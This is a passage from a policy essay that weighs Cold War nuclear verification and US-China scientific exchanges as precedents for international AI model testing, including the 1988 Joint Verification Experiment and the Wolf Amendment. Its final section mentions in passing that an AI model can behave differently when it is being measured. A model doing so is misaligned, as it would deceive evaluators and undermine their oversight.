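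Soviet officials had insisted on a method that would reveal a bomb's yield but not its design. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes a 105-page agreement, fences around the Soviet camp and the measuring cables, and searches of personal belongings. In one search, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed. Those three did not go back, but the work continued.

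When Soviet crews couldn't drill a straight enough hole for the American cable, the Soviets let the Americans fly in an American rig. Troy Wade, the Energy Department's senior weapons official, had expected them to refuse, according to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007). Wade also says an earlier treaty included a procedure, which the two countries never used, to keep visitors from spying with their instruments. The visitors would bring two complete sets, and the hosts could take them apart and choose which one the visitors used.

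The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX measured their own explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. Both sides could have been reporting honestly, because the American method had an error of about 30%.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December. A new protocol let each country use either method on the other's tests above 50 kilotons, as the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) sets out. The experiment had therefore helped remove a technical objection to a treaty that both governments now wanted.

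Van der Vink and Paine doubt that the objection was ever the real obstacle. They argue that seismic methods were already good enough, and that officials who wanted to keep testing bombs demanded better verification to delay a complete ban. Pentagon officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300, but the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading as 150 or less was about 1 in 40.

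Wade remembers the motive differently and says Reagan told officials to find a way to verify a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine worked for organisations that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they had an interest in defending seismology. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban, wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues" because the method was no use for detecting secret tests. That makes the accusation of deliberate delay more credible. Supporters of chip controls could also use the uncertainty in AI tests to cause delay, by repeatedly asking for another test.

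### Why the West relaxed its controls

The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington began refusing almost all licences for the most advanced goods. It dropped that policy in May 1989, nine months after the Nevada explosion. GAO's *Export Controls* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, attributes the change to the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, though the timing also fits the idea that cooperation led Washington to ease its restrictions. Over the rest of 1989, officials approved only about $1.3 million in exports of these advanced goods.

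The big reductions in CoCom's control list came after communist governments fell in Eastern Europe. Members cut the list by a third in June 1990 and agreed in May 1991 to halve what remained. White House statements (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990, 1991) cite political change in the Soviet bloc, new military priorities and technologies that had become too widespread to control. They don't mention nuclear verification. A National Academies study adds that West Europeans no longer found a Soviet invasion credible and saw the East as a market.

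The order of events also counts against a large role for the experiment. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reports that CoCom's members decided in January 1988 to shorten the list, although they also promised stricter enforcement. The two governments had not yet signed the agreement on the experiment. The June 1990 cut came before the Senate approved the treaty. The American proposal of May 1990 would have freed for export to all destinations only computers up to half the speed that CoCom's rules then allowed in licences for China. China had access to faster computers than the Soviet Union did, although it had not held a joint nuclear experiment with the United States.

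The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* calls the project "a product of the thaw" that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. The looser controls also came largely from that thaw. The experiment may have helped a little by making the two sides less suspicious, since the leader of the Soviet technical team thought its main result was the chance to get to know American physicists. But officials had much stronger reasons to relax the controls.

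Technology controls have obstructed cooperation before. In 1979 American negotiators proposed putting a US seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet side accepted a few months later. By then Washington had tightened its controls in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and decided it couldn't send the equipment. Zhipu's place on the Entity List could similarly hold up a delivery of private test tools.

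### The weapons laboratories and the Cox Report

In July 1994 a State Department official asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control. Three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. Prindle, who took part as a project manager at Sandia, describes the work in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998).

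The laboratories shared methods for guarding and counting nuclear material and for checking compliance with a test ban. For the main project, planned for July 1998 near Beijing, the Chinese supplied a vault with nuclear material and the devices to measure it, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The Americans sent no money to China. To protect secrets, the programme kept to a narrow list of subjects, and a US interagency group reviewed the contacts.

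The Chinese side was cautious too. In 1996 two Chinese institutes turned down a joint study of seismic waves from mining blasts. One considered the subject outside its remit, and the other feared that the data could help outsiders work out the size of China's past nuclear tests. That fear was reasonable, because information that American visitors gathered about China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of those tests more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association.

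The exchanges are not known to have led the United States to relax any export controls. They were partly meant to strengthen China's controls. In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories help a government decide which nuclear goods to restrict, the same week China issued new rules of its own.

A scandal that began with satellite launches ended the exchanges. In mid-1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate American companies that had launched satellites on Chinese rockets, and that October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. Its public report of May 1999 charged China with stealing classified information on seven American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua,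 1999) quotes the report's argument that the exchanges helped China to target American weapons scientists. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) recounts that the US government cancelled the programme in the aftermath.

China denied the charges. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique published at Stanford, found many of them poorly supported. Di Capua, one of the contributors, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and so had a programme to defend. But a separate review for the US intelligence agencies had been unable to determine how much China had learned from spying and how much from publications, conferences or its own research. Di Capua argues that officials recognised the risk in the exchanges from the start and controlled it.

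The programme ended despite those precautions. An AI testing exchange could end the same way if Washington extended its accusations of distillation to the exchange's staff, whether or not they had leaked anything.

### The 2011 bar on space cooperation

NASA and China signed an agreement in 1997 on space geodesy, the measurement of the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity, and renewed it in 2010. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China, and work under the agreement stopped. NASA announced in 2013 that it would resume (Kulacki 2013, *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation*). Fourteen years of uncontroversial cooperation did not prevent the restriction, although geodesy was probably too small to influence many votes in Congress.

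The bar, known as the Wolf Amendment, has exceptions. Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reports that NASA's head could meet a Chinese official after the agency told Congress, at least 30 days in advance, that the talks would not harm American security or economic interests. In practice, people avoided contacts they weren't sure were legal. The Space Review finds that the amendment has discouraged nearly all potential cooperation.

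An article from CSIS argues that the bar only encouraged China to speed up its own space programme. In 2024 China brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon and invited scientists from every country to apply to study them, which left Americans unsure whether they could legally take part (Hu and Tang (2024), in *Wolf Amendment Can't Curb China's Space Feats*). But China had its own reasons to explore space, so its success is weak evidence that the bar sped up its programme.

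Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* explains that the amendment generally permits activities involving additional countries. If Congress passed a similar rule for CAISI, a test with CAICT alone would be illegal, but an exercise run by Singapore with several countries might still be possible. Such a rule could last a long time, since Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment every year, according to Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021).

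### Whether cooperation came first

| | Nuclear experiment, 1988 | Weapons laboratories, 1990s | Space geodesy, from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the two sides shared | Yield measurements, past test data, rock samples | Ways to guard and count nuclear material | Measurements of the Earth |
| Protection of secrets | Fences, searches, a detailed agreement | Narrow subjects, review by several agencies | From 2011, a security notice to Congress |
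| Technology restrictions | Loosened from 1989, mainly for other reasons | No known relaxation | Congress restricted cooperation itself |
| What ended it | It finished as planned | Espionage charges | The 2011 bar, until work resumed |

Technical cooperation mostly began after political tensions had eased, and it stopped when American politics turned against China. The nuclear experiment is the best evidence that cooperation can itself ease tensions, because it helped bring a treaty into force. But the governments had decided to improve relations before they let each other's scientists in.

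Cooperation may still have slower effects that these dates don't show. Contacts from the experiment grew into more than 20 years of joint work between American and Russian weapons scientists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. But the scientists' friendships didn't stop relations between the two governments from deteriorating, and neither government marked the experiment's 30th anniversary in 2018.

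### Where the comparison with AI fails

Bucknall and colleagues cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent for rivals working together on AI safety. But measuring a bomb is simpler than testing a model, because a bomb's yield is a single number and a bomb can't behave differently because someone is measuring it. The seismic waves from a large explosion also reach foreign stations whether or not the host agrees, while an unreleased model on a company's servers produces no comparable signal.

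The explosion also destroyed the bomb, so the visitors took home measurements and rock samples but no weapon they could copy. A tester who receives a closed model's weights has the whole product and could copy it. Open-weight models are easy to copy too, but that helps testers.

In 1988 the American and Soviet governments controlled the weapons, the test sites and most of the scientists. Private companies own today's frontier models, so a president couldn't offer them for testing as easily as Reagan offered a nuclear explosion for measurement.

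AI also changes much faster. The experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion, and the treaty took 16 years from signature to entry into force. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 in about three months. A treaty that named particular tests would be out of date before anyone ratified it, so governments would have to agree on how to update the tests.

The most useful precedent is the exchange of data on past explosions. The Americans had been judging Soviet bombs with a formula based largely on their own test site, and results from known Soviet explosions helped them correct it. CAISI and CAICT could similarly learn to interpret each other's scores by exchanging results on the same downloadable model.
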